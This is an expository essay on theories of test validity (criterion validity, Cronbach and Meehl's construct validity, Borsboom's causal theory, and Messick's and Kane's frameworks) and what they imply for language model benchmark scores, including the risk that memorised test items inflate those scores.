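# The causal theory of test validity and what it requires of language model scores

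## What is a valid test, and how did the question become disputed?

A test is valid, in the oldest and plainest sense of the term, when it measures what its makers claim it measures. The concept comes from psychology and education, where researchers have argued over it for about a century and, according to Zumbo in *A dialectic on validity*, still have no agreed definition. The argument has lately reached artificial intelligence, where companies and researchers report the abilities of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, as test scores. Whether a high score in mathematics means that a model can do mathematics is a question about validity.

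### The parts of a test

A class of ten-year-olds sits an arithmetic test of twenty sums, each of which is called an item. The scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and a child's score is the total. The teacher cares about the score only because it may show how good the child is at arithmetic. In this example, arithmetic ability is the attribute, which is the property of the test-taker that the teacher wants to measure.

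A teacher cannot observe arithmetic ability directly, so she infers it from what a pupil writes on paper. Psychologists use the word construct for a theoretical term that stands for something they cannot observe directly, such as "anxiety" or "intelligence". Having such a term doesn't guarantee that it refers to a single real attribute. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, warned that testers assume there is a trait called reading which varies from child to child, when "it may be a dozen traits erroneously called one."

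A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that statisticians posit to account for a pattern in data. Suppose the children who get 7 × 8 right on a test also tend to get 144 ÷ 12 right, and the same holds across the other items. A statistician can model this pattern by giving each child a value on a single latent variable and letting the chance of a right answer on every item rise with that value. In the usual models, once a child's value is fixed, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. A good fit between model and answers does not by itself justify calling the variable "arithmetic ability", since much the same pattern could arise if the children differed mainly in how carefully they copy down figures.

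### Benchmarks have the same parts

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school math word problems, and the metric is "exact match", which credits an answer only if it matches the stored one.

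Each part of the benchmark corresponds to a part of a classroom test. The word problems are the items, exact match is the scoring rule, the language models are the test-takers, and the phenomenon takes the place of the attribute. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, illustrates the comparison with a single item, which asks the test-taker to continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 receives an error of 0, and any other answer receives an error of 1. The overall score is the average error over all items, whether the test-taker is a child or a program.

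Freiesleben considers the validity theory behind psychological tests far more mature than anything in machine learning, and a review by Bean and colleagues is consistent with that judgement. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence that the benchmark represents the phenomenon it targets. Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, covering terms such as "harmlessness" whose meaning researchers have not settled.

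### Kelley's formula

The standard short definition of validity goes back to Kelley, a professor of education and psychology at Stanford, who wrote that the problem of validity is "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure." Standardized tests were then spreading quickly through American schools. Kelley observed that nobody would ask whether a test was valid if a teacher had made it for private use. Once the same tests circulated widely, and very different tests went by the same name, even complacent educators began to doubt them.

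Kelley separated validity from reliability, which is how accurately a test measures whatever it does measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. Kelley imagined marking English composition by counting the words of more than seven letters and subtracting the number of short ones. Any two markers would agree on the score, but it would have little to do with English composition as people ordinarily understand it.

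The formula is hard to dispute but almost as hard to apply, because it is unclear how anyone would find out whether a reading test really measures reading. Kelley gave two answers. First, competent judges examine the questions and the testing conditions and form an opinion about what they call upon. The "final measure", however, is the correlation between scores and later success or failure. Within sixteen pages of his book, Kelley had moved from what a test measures to what it predicts, apparently without regarding this as a change of subject.

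### Criterion validity

Many of Kelley's contemporaries and successors took the correlation to be the whole matter. Their approach, criterion validity, needs a criterion: some outcome outside the test, such as school marks or performance in a job. The tester collects a test score *x* and a criterion score *y* for each person and computes the correlation coefficient

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

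where the barred letters are averages. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when people who score above average on the test tend also to be above average on the criterion, and close to 0 when neither score gives any linear guide to the other. If the criterion comes later, testers speak of predictive validity; if both measures come at about the same time, of concurrent validity. Shaw and Crisp (2011), in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, quote the boldest statement of the view, from the psychologist J. P. Guilford in 1946: "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates."

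For some purposes, a test only needs to predict an outcome. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. If scores on a block test predict something the employer does care about, the test is useful even before anyone explains why they predict it.

Guilford's definition of validity as correlation has a problem as an account of measurement. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with arithmetic scores because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. By Guilford's wording, a shoe-fitter's gauge would therefore be a valid arithmetic test. If we object that nobody would choose arithmetic scores as the criterion for a shoe gauge, we are relying on something other than the correlation to choose the criterion.

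The criterion also needs validating. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychologist who wants to know whether counting the dots in a figure from a drawing test is a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient counts no dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him rigid because, although he seemed easygoing, he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good, or as poor, a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, and we treat one as the test and the other as the standard only out of habit.

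Testers sometimes even come to trust a test over the criterion they first used to judge it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Cronbach and Meehl remarked in 1955 that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of his stupidity, psychologists no longer concluded that the test had failed. They asked instead what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back the child's work. If testers can rightly overrule the criterion that first gave them reason to trust a test, the test's validity can't consist in agreement with that criterion.

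### Construct validity and the nomological network

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test publishers should investigate before releasing a test. It recognized four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. Content validity concerns whether the items fairly sample some domain, as twenty sums might sample a year's syllabus. Construct validity, which was new, was meant for cases where no criterion or list of content fully defines what the tester wants to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, two members of the committee, then developed the idea in their own article.

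They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance," and they ask which constructs account for the differences in people's scores. In their example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology examination. This correlation can be used to predict sweating without deciding what X measures. But a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic aspiration, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Of the two interpretations, only anxiety fits these results.

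This procedure relies on what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, the system of laws in which a construct occurs. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* explains that "nomological" comes from Greek and means "lawful". Some of the laws link constructs to one another, some link constructs to observable things, and others link observable things to one another. The laws may be rough statistical tendencies, but at least some must involve observations for the construct to count as scientific.

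For example, suppose a theory holds that more intelligent people pick up more general knowledge and commit fewer crimes. The network then links intelligence positively to general knowledge and negatively to criminal behaviour, and links these in turn to quiz scores and court records. A psychologist who proposes a new intelligence test adds a link from intelligence to the test score, and can then predict that the scores will correlate positively with quiz results and negatively with convictions. If both correlations appear, they support the claim that the test measures intelligence. If either is missing, that alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the new test, in the quiz or court records, or in the theory.

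The network also supplies the meaning of the word "intelligence", and this second role caused more argument later. Cronbach and Meehl held that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They accepted that a patchy network therefore leaves its constructs vague, and they thought psychology's networks were patchy. They wrote that we will be able to say what anxiety is when we know all the laws that involve it.

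Meanings can therefore change as evidence comes in. In their example, an investigator assembles seven subtests of "intellect". Four of them correlate with one another (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities), while the other three do not (reaction time, judging the middle of a line and telling two close touches apart). The investigator concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Later findings support this at first, but then a test in which people arrange blocks after mimed instructions proves to correlate strongly with the original four. This casts doubt on the purely verbal interpretation, and the investigator has to reconsider what intelligence is.

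On this view validity comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl sketched a way to put bounds on it, based on the fact that the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose theorists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does call on creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36%, so that share would lie between 36% and 84%. This interval is wide, but few researchers have calculated even such rough bounds. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that psychologists use the term "construct validity" everywhere but seldom follow the advice to quantify it with a network,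 so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### The same answers for different reasons

Two children in the arithmetic class could both score twenty out of twenty, one by working out every sum and the other by seeing the test the day before and memorizing the answers.

Kelley knew of a mild form of this problem. He noted that a child who meets a question on Monday has to think, while on Tuesday the same question mainly calls on memory, and he concluded that giving the same test twice makes it look more reliable than it is. Cronbach and Meehl connected the problem to validity. They recommended watching people as they work, because a low score on a mathematics test means something different if the errors come from misreading the questions. They also took up a distinction about coaching. A test may still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises both test scores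 and a pupil's intellectual work in school, but it is a poor measure if coaching raises only the scores.

Developers train language models on enormous bodies of text. As Freiesleben points out, that text may include the test items, in which case a model's score may reflect memorized answers.

Theorists disagree about how much the difference between the two children matters. For those who judge validity by a test's correlation with a criterion, it matters only if it weakens that correlation. Cronbach and Meehl would expect it to show in the network, since a child who has memorized one paper should do badly on the next. But if the two children behaved alike in every relation the network contains, nothing in the network would distinguish them. Samuel Messick, whose work shaped the field from the 1980s, defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences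 and actions that people base on scores. How a child reached the answers is one of several kinds of evidence for that judgement. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden set a stricter condition in 2004. They argued that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores, which makes validity depend on what produced the answers.

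## What does the causal theory of validity claim, and why?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set two conditions for a test to be valid for measuring an attribute. The existence condition is that the attribute exists. The causal condition is that "variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes." A test is valid if and only if it meets both conditions, even if it has other flaws.

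Borsboom sets out the theory at length in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. He argues that nobody can measure a thing that does not exist, and that if the thing exists but does not affect a procedure's outcome, the procedure measures something else or nothing. He expected many readers to say they tell their students this all the time, yet he could hardly find it stated in the previous two decades of writing on validity.

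For the arithmetic class, the existence condition requires that arithmetic ability exists, and the causal condition requires that differences in it are part of why the children's marks differ. The shoe-fitter's gauge fails the causal condition because arithmetic ability doesn't affect the size of a child's feet, even though the gauge's readings correlate with arithmetic scores.

It can help to restate the causal condition as a claim about intervention, although the 2004 definition doesn't mention interventions. Suppose someone could raise the arithmetic ability of a whole class and leave everything else, including the test and the marking, as it was. If the test is valid for arithmetic ability, some such change would alter the distribution of scores. Write *A* for the attribute, *X* for the score, and *do(A = a)* for setting the attribute to the level *a*. Then the condition is that

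$$P(X \mid do(A=a)) \neq P(X \mid do(A=a'))$$

for at least one pair of levels *a* and *a′*. The *do* separates making the attribute take a value from finding that it has that value. The children whom a teacher finds to be good at arithmetic have bigger feet on average, but teaching a class more arithmetic would leave its feet alone.

Borsboom doesn't require the intervention to be possible in practice, since a causal relation can be real even where an experiment is impossible. His claim is also weaker than the restatement may suggest. He defends only the claim that differences in intelligence between people are one cause of differences in their IQ scores, and rejects the claim that John's intelligence causes John's score. The restatement therefore has to compare groups of test-takers with different levels of the attribute, but doesn't have to describe a change within any one of them.

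### How the definition came about

The same three researchers, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, had given a different answer shortly before in *Validity and Truth* (2003). They defined a test as valid for an attribute exactly when it is true that its scores measure the attribute. The difficulty was then to explain what "measure" means, so they worked out what would make the sentence "IQ-scores measure intelligence" true under three theories of measurement.

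In fundamental measurement theory, to measure is to assign numbers that preserve observable relations between people. IQ scores don't do this, because two people with different patterns of right and wrong answers can receive the same total. By this standard, the claim that IQ tests measure intelligence is false, and so are nearly all similar claims in psychology. Classical test theory defines a person's "true score" as the average she would get over endless repetitions of the test. If intelligence is the true score on an IQ test, the claim is true by definition, and every other test is equally valid for its own true score. Latent variable theory, in its simplest form, requires that expected scores rise with one latent variable and depend on nothing else once that variable is fixed, which may or may not be true.

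The paper found no logical or empirical argument that forced a choice between these theories. It concluded, to its authors' surprise, that the meaning of validity is partly indeterminate, and that "do IQ-scores really measure intelligence?" becomes a purely factual question only after someone has chosen a theory of measurement.

Borsboom had given up this conclusion by the time he wrote the preface to his dissertation. He now thought that the theories worth keeping had a common core. Latent variable models already treat the attribute as a common cause of the answers to the items. Fundamental measurement theory requires experimental control over the attribute, which he read as requiring the ability to intervene in a causal system. If we relax that requirement because some real causes are beyond anyone's control, we still require a causal relation. He dismissed classical test theory as no account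 of measurement. He kept realism about the attribute and a causal relation between it and the scores, and these became the two conditions.

I think Borsboom makes the choice that the 2003 argument left open here, rather than refuting that argument. To make fundamental measurement theory fit, he had to drop its requirement that the relations be observable and allow for random error. The theory's defenders might well say that little of it was left.

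The dissertation's chapter on validity grew out of the manuscript that became the 2004 article. *The concept of validity*, a chapter of Borsboom's book *Measuring the Mind* (2005), opens in nearly the same words. He and other colleagues restated the view in *The end of construct validity* (2009). It is less clear whether he still holds it. Ramminger and Jacobs, who compare several conceptions of validity in *Primacy of theory?* (2024), are careful not to attribute it to him today, because his more recent work treats psychological attributes as "organizing principles" and tries to rehabilitate content validity.

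### Validity and validation

Borsboom first argues that theorists have confused validity, a property that a test has or lacks, with validation, the research people do to find out whether a test has it. He compares this to confusing truth with theory testing. A theory may be true before anyone has tested it, and testing doesn't make it true. On this view, many of the "validities" in the textbooks are names for research procedures. Researchers speak of face validity when they ask people what they think of a test, and of predictive validity when they check whether it predicts something interesting. Borsboom thinks Messick makes the same mistake by defining validity as a judgement about evidence, because validity is what the judgement is about.

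Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. On the causal theory, interpretations of phlogiston measurements were never valid, because there was never any phlogiston to measure. *The end of construct validity* objects that if validity instead reflects how strong the evidence is for an interpretation, then these interpretations "were valid" in the seventeenth century and "became invalid" when the theory fell.

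A second example challenges the doctrine that validity belongs to interpretations of scores and not to tests. Borsboom invented a "number test" with one question, which asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute, and reports that they don't correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. The evidence supports this interpretation, so it is valid, yet nobody would call the test valid. A defender of the doctrine may answer that it only covers interpretations of the form "test X measures attribute Y". Borsboom replies that a valid interpretation is then just a true one, and the word "valid" adds nothing.

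(The number test is a little too neat. People's choices of number presumably depend on something, such as a liking for round figures, and by the causal definition the test would be valid for that. The example works better with the modest interpretation that the test doesn't measure intelligence.)

The distinction seems to me plainly right, since a claim can be well supported by evidence and still be false. But it doesn't settle whether testers ought to use the word "validity" for the evidence or for the truth of the claim. Somebody who uses the word for a judgement can say without absurdity that the chemists' confidence in phlogiston was reasonable and later stopped being so, much as a jury can reach a sound verdict on the evidence and still convict the wrong man. Borsboom grants that terminology is a matter of convention. The distinction also doesn't favour causes over correlations, because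 the correlation between two sets of scores in a population is also a fact about the world, which researchers may estimate well or badly. Guilford could therefore have accepted the whole argument and kept his definition of validity.

### What a construct refers to

Borsboom argues separately for the existence condition. He cannot see how "Test X measures the attitude towards nuclear energy" and "Attitudes do not exist" could both be true. He thinks that construct validity, as Cronbach and Meehl set it up, allows both, because it gives a construct a meaning without requiring that it refer to anything. He illustrates the difference between meaning and reference with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning, since one is the last star visible in the morning and the other the first visible in the evening, but both refer to the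 planet Venus.

On Borsboom's reading, a nomological network defines intelligence as whatever has the relations the network lists. For example, a network might relate intelligence to knowledge and crime. If an IQ test correlates .5 with a knowledge test and −.4 with months spent in prison, the observed relations match the theoretical ones, and construct validity theory holds that validity consists in this match. But many other things, such as years of schooling, plausibly have the same two relations. A theory in physics may be specific enough that only one quantity fits all its relations. Psychology, Borsboom writes, has "nomological sketchwork", and none of its terms has a description that fits only one attribute.

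Cronbach and Meehl had admitted that patchy networks make constructs vague. Borsboom's complaint is more serious than vagueness, because a description that fits intelligence, schooling and several other things doesn't identify which attribute the tester is talking about. He adds that lawlike networks usually come at the end of a successful line of research. A psychologist should be able to suspect that an IQ test measures intelligence before she has such a network, but strictly speaking she can't if validity consists in a match with one.

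If the word "intelligence" is taken to refer to something real, a match between predicted and observed correlations corroborates the hypothesis that intelligence produces the test scores, and a mismatch indicates that something is wrong somewhere. Both are evidence about validity, but validity doesn't consist in either. Borsboom finds a hint of this view in his opponents' advice to rule out rival hypotheses, since there must be some hypothesis that these rivals compete with. It can't be the hypothesis that the test is useful, because a test can be useful for reasons unrelated to measurement. His example is that the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale comes in a heavy box that could be used to hit people.

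Scholars disagree about whether Cronbach and Meehl held the view Borsboom attacks. Ramminger and Jacobs leave open whether construct validity depends on scientific realism or on logical positivism, the philosophical movement that tried to keep unobservable entities out of science, and they cite scholars on the realist side. They also note that Cronbach later thought it had been a mistake to express the idea in positivist language. Cronbach and Meehl did describe a construct as a postulated attribute of people, and Borsboom concedes that a realist reading of their article comes very close to his own theory. His argument therefore counts against a particular way of using networks but leaves much of Cronbach and Meehl's practical advice intact.

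An appeal to reality may not solve the problem that Borsboom found in networks. If a loose description can't distinguish intelligence from similar attributes, then a psychologist who says that "intelligence" refers to something real still hasn't said what it refers to. Borsboom comes close to admitting this at the end of his chapter, where he suggests that validation researchers may struggle less to find out what a test measures than to find out what they intend to measure.

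One can also argue that the definition of validity should not require the attribute to exist. Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, separates construct validity, which is a feature of a measure relative to a construct, from construct legitimacy, which is a feature of the construct itself, and attributes much of the confusion among psychologists to a failure to distinguish the two. On this view, a doubt about whether intelligence exists is a doubt about the construct's legitimacy, and it would be misleading to raise it as an objection to a particular IQ test. A defender of the causal theory would have to reply that a test can't be sensitive to an attribute that doesn't exist, so judging whether the test is valid always requires judging whether the attribute exists.

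### Causes and correlations

According to Borsboom, the idea that validity is a kind of correlation outlived criterion validity because many psychologists merely replaced the criterion with the construct. They still thought of validity as a high correlation, but now between the scores and something unobservable. He objects that correlation lacks the direction of measurement, which runs from the world to the instrument. He gives several cases in which he thinks the correlational view leads to absurdity.

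Guilford accepted that a test is valid for anything it correlates with. In the social sciences, nearly everything correlates with nearly everything else, if only slightly, so on his view every test would be valid to some degree for almost every attribute. The causal theory avoids this result because most things that correlate with a test score have no effect on it.

Borsboom uses thunder and lightning to argue against equating validity with correlation. Borsboom supposes that an observer who records the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning would find a perfect correlation, because both depend on how severe the electrical discharge is and how far away it happens. If correlation were validity, the sound meter would be a perfectly valid measure of lightning. Borsboom thinks it obvious that the observer is measuring the sound and can only use it to infer the light. The example works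 if "intensity" means brightness at the observer's position, because brightness and loudness are then joint effects of the discharge. If it means the strength of the discharge itself, then the discharge causes the thunder, and the sound meter is a valid measure of lightning by the causal definition.

The example of the rods relies on the fact that a correlation depends on the population. Error-free readings from a metre stick correlate perfectly with the lengths of the rods in most collections. Borsboom says that if every rod in a collection is 4.2 feet long, the correlation drops to zero, so on the correlational theory the stick would stop being a valid measure of length. Ramminger and Jacobs point out that the correlation is in fact undefined, because its formula divides by zero when one variable doesn't vary. The correlational theorist still can't call the stick valid for these rods, but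 the causal theorist can, because the causal condition is that differences in length would produce differences in the readings if there were any.

A defender of the correlational view could answer that validity is the correlation in some broad reference population, such as rods in general. This handles the case of the equal rods fairly well, but the defender must then justify the choice of population. The causal theory also depends on populations to some extent, since Borsboom allows that an attribute may affect test scores in one population and not in another.

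The conditional reading also explains why the definition needs an existence condition, which can look redundant because anything that causes something must exist. If the causal condition only concerns what would happen if the attribute varied, it could hold trivially for phlogiston, which never varies because it doesn't exist.

Height and weight are the hardest example for the theory. Borsboom writes that they correlate at about .80 in the general population, but that nobody measures people's height by weighing them. It seems right that a scale isn't a test of height, but the causal definition doesn't clearly exclude it. Tall people are heavier partly because they are taller. If someone could make a group of people taller without changing their build, their readings on the scale would go up. Differences in height therefore cause differences in the readings, so by the definition the scale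 is a valid test of height.

Height affects the scale only through weight, so it has no effect when weight is held fixed. This isn't enough to show that the scale doesn't measure height, because every attribute works through intermediate steps. For example, a child's arithmetic ability has no effect on her marks if we hold fixed what she writes on the paper. The definition doesn't specify which steps turn a measurement into an inference.

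Borsboom seems willing to accept such results. He says that IQ tests are valid for dyslexia, motivation and reading ability as well as for intelligence, because differences in any of these would cause differences in scores. He also imagines someone who judges the genetic quality of seeds by the height of the grass they produce. After a gardener mows half the lawn, the grass's height is a valid measure of where the mower has been. To measure only one attribute, the tester has to choose a population in which the others don't vary, or block their effects, as testers do when they tell people that a personality questionnaire has no right or wrong answers.

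The causal theory shortens Guilford's long list of things a test is valid for, with a good reason for each deletion, but it leaves more than one thing on the list. An arithmetic test is valid for arithmetic ability, and also for eyesight, sleep and years of schooling if differences in these cause differences in the marks.

### Reliability, bias and prediction

Because the theory requires so little for validity, many of a test's other merits and faults need different names. Borsboom distinguishes whether a test measures the attribute, which he thinks is a yes-or-no question, from how well it does so.

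A simple linear model, which is an illustration and not part of the 2004 definition, makes the separation easy to see. Let each score be

$$X = \lambda A + \beta B + E$$

where *A* is the intended attribute, *B* is some other attribute, *E* is random error, and the three are independent. If *A* exists, the test is valid for it whenever λ is not zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random. Give *A* and *B* a variance of 1 each. A test with λ = 1, β = 0 and an error variance of 9 has a reliability of 1/10, and it is valid for *A*. A test with λ = 0, β = 3 and an error variance of 1 has a reliability of 9/10, and it is invalid for *A*.

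Kelley had already noted that a test can be reliable without being valid. Under the causal theory, a test can also be valid and very unreliable, which contradicts the standard textbook rule that validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. That limit would be about .32 for the first of these tests. Borsboom accepts that it limits how well the scores can predict anything else, but denies that it has any bearing on validity. He thinks reliability depends on validity instead, because it makes no sense to ask how precisely a test measures intelligence unless it measures intelligence.

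The claim that a test is either valid or not is easier to criticize. Borsboom defends it by saying that a causal relation, unlike a correlation, doesn't come in degrees. Whether an effect exists may be a yes-or-no matter, but effects differ in size. On this view, a test with λ = 0.01 is as valid as one with λ = 1, so calling both "valid" doesn't much help anyone choose between them.

His better reason for refusing to grade validity is that the merits of tests don't all fall on a single scale. Suppose intelligence accounts for more of the variation in Wechsler scores than in scores on the Stanford-Binet, another intelligence test, but the Wechsler is biased against women and the Stanford-Binet isn't. We have no agreed way to weigh one advantage against the other. It is harder still to say whether an intelligence test is more valid for intelligence than an extraversion scale is for extraversion.

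Bias is a failure of measurement invariance, the condition that test-takers with the same level of the attribute have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. Borsboom's example is an intelligence test whose scores also depend on knowing English vocabulary, which some ethnic groups know less well. In the model, vocabulary is *B*, and β is not zero. Such a test is unfair to those groups, but differences in intelligence may still cause differences in its scores, and if they do, the test is valid for intelligence. This follows from the definition of validity, though Borsboom acknowledges that it may sound counterintuitive.

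Prediction and measurement also call for different kinds of items. Items that measure the same attribute correlate with one another, so once a tester knows the answers to some of them, the rest add little information. To predict an outcome such as how often people join in group discussions, she should get better results from items that are nearly uncorrelated with one another, because each adds information that the others don't. Such a collection will usually measure several attributes. A tester who selects items purely for prediction therefore tends to destroy the test as a measure of any one attribute, even if the test becomes more useful.

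Freedom from bias can conflict with uniform prediction too, as Borsboom shows with a result due to Millsap. Take a test with λ = 1, β = 0 and an error variance of 1, and suppose that job performance depends equally on *A* in two groups. The slope of the line that best predicts performance from scores is then proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+1}$$

which is 0.5 in a group where *A* has a variance of 1 and 0.8 in a group where it has a variance of 4. The test is unbiased, but the same score predicts different performance in the two groups. Borsboom imagines a medical training programme that would have to admit people from one ethnic group at an IQ of 115 and from another at 120 in order to apply the same standard of expected performance. A single cut-off would look fairer and would select worse doctors. He concludes that good measurement, good prediction and fair treatment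 are separate aims which sometimes conflict, and that a single quantity called validity can't stand for all of them.

Some scores fall outside the theory. A researcher may compute a person's socioeconomic status by adding up salary, education and the quality of the neighbourhood. The status doesn't cause the salary, because the researcher constructed the status from the salary and the other figures. Borsboom calls this indexing and distinguishes it from measurement. A question about annual income can be a valid or invalid measure of income, but which variables belong in the index is a matter of convention and usefulness.

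For tests that do claim to measure something, Borsboom and his co-authors argue that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. A table of correlations, however large, can't replace knowledge of those processes. In the arithmetic class, the researcher needs to know how a child gets from reading 7 × 8 to writing 56.

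## How does it differ from Messick's unified validity?

Samuel Messick also wanted researchers to find out how people get from a question to an answer, but he treated this research as one of several kinds of evidence. He saw validity as the judgement a tester reaches after weighing all the evidence. Messick died in 1998, six years before Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden published the causal theory. Michael Kane, who reworked Messick's view into a more practical procedure, has since taken up the argument.

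### One judgement about evidence

Testers had long divided validity into content, criterion and construct validity, and often treated the three as substitutes. A publisher whose experts had approved the items might see no need for other evidence. In *Meaning and Values in Test Validation*, Messick (1988) proposed a single framework in which content, criteria and consequences all bear on hypotheses about what the scores mean. His 1989 chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement* gave the definition that later writers usually quote.

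Messick (1995) gives nearly the same definition in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, where he calls validity "an overall evaluative judgment" of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on test scores. A teacher who concludes from a score of six out of twenty that a child is weak at arithmetic is making an interpretation. Moving the child to a slower group is an action, and it needs further support because even a child who is weak at arithmetic may learn no more there.

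Messick kept the name "construct validity" for the overall judgement of validity. He extended it well beyond the cases Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, to any evidence that bears on the meaning of scores. A correlation between scores and later job performance therefore counts as evidence about the construct, provided the tester can explain why the two should be related.

### What can go wrong with a score

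Messick names two main threats to validity and thinks both affect every assessment to some extent. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow. An arithmetic test made up of twenty addition problems leaves out most of arithmetic, even if it ranks children well at adding. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct makes scores differ in a consistent way.

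Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard for some people, as when a science exam uses sentences that weak readers can't follow. It can also make a test too easy. Messick's examples include clues in the format of a question, a comprehension passage that some readers already know well, and a sight-reading exercise that the musician has already practised. People who benefit in these ways get "invalidly high" scores, as would the child who saw the arithmetic test the day before.

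Deciding which variation in scores is irrelevant can be hard, because it depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may seem irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that the American mathematics teachers' council had defined.

Under the causal theory, neither threat makes a test invalid as long as the intended attribute still affects the scores. Borsboom would call the test of twenty additions a valid but poor test of arithmetic ability, whereas Messick would call it less valid than a broader one.

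### Six aspects of the judgement

Messick distinguishes six aspects of construct validity, which he meant to be checked before reaching one judgement. The arithmetic teacher could check them as follows.

- Content: she checks that the twenty sums cover the important parts of the year's arithmetic.
- Substantive: she needs a theory of how children do sums, and evidence that these children do them in that way.
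- Structural: she asks whether a single total makes sense, since it lets strong multiplication make up for weak division.
- Generalizability: she finds out whether other sums, another day or another marker would give much the same results.
- External: she compares the scores with other measures, expecting a high correlation with a second mathematics test and a lower one with spelling.
- Consequential: she looks at what happens when people use the scores, including whether children learn more in the groups she puts them in.

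The substantive aspect of Messick's theory comes closest to the causal theory. Messick suggests asking people to think aloud, recording their eye movements, timing parts of a task and building computer models of how they solve it. He says that direct study of these processes is "possibly most illuminating of all". But he holds that validity doesn't depend on any one form of evidence. A tester who can't study the response process may still have a good case for validity if the other evidence is strong enough and she can justify the omission.

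For Messick, harm done by a test counts against its validity only when the harm comes from a flaw in the test. He explicitly denies that harm alone makes a test invalid, though readers often take the consequential aspect to mean this. If some children get low scores because the test contains irrelevant difficulties, their loss is evidence of invalidity. If a sound test shows that they have learned less arithmetic, the result may call for a change in social policy, but it isn't evidence against the test.

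In Messick's view, a good outcome does not justify a distorted score. When he wrote, psychologists were debating whether to adjust test scores for minority groups to make selection fairer. He thought such adjustments changed what the scores meant, and that psychologists should distinguish them from valid assessment of the original construct.

Messick insisted that values belong inside validity. When some specialists complained that social consequences overloaded the concept, he replied that he was only exposing values that had always been there. Calling a set of answers "competence" or "creativity" already praises whoever scores well. This is a good reason to examine the names of tests, but it doesn't show that validity must include evaluating them, since a chemist can measure the purity of gold accurately whether or not she approves of people wanting it.

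### The *Standards* and Kane's arguments

Three American associations, representing educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, quotes the 1999 edition, which defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the score interpretations involved in a proposed use. The 2014 edition keeps this approach. Both editions list five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

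Five of Messick's six aspects have an obvious counterpart in this list, and only generalizability has no heading of its own. The *Standards* illustrate evidence about response processes with a test of mathematical reasoning, where it matters whether candidates reason about the material or follow a standard procedure. Borsboom wants validation research to establish this kind of fact, but the *Standards* treat evidence of it as one of five kinds, and a tester uses whichever kinds her interpretation needs.

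Critics complained that Messick's scheme gave test developers no way to tell where to start or stop collecting evidence. Kane's argument-based approach tries to solve this problem. The tester first writes down an interpretive argument, the chain of inferences from the scores to a conclusion or decision. She then examines each inference and the plausible alternatives to it. She needs stronger evidence for strong claims than for modest ones.

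Hathcoat gives the example of twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. If a lecturer uses the scores only to show what students have learned in her course, it may be enough to compare the questions with the course's aims. She would need much more evidence to say that the scores show an aptitude for statistics, and the university would need still more before using them to place students in academic programmes.

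Messick liked this approach but thought that a tester's argument could leave out something important. In 1992 Kane had examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noticed that none of them concerned the use of a total score. In a total score, strength in one algebra skill can make up for weakness in another, even if the student is still unready for calculus. Messick therefore wanted testers to check their arguments against his six aspects.

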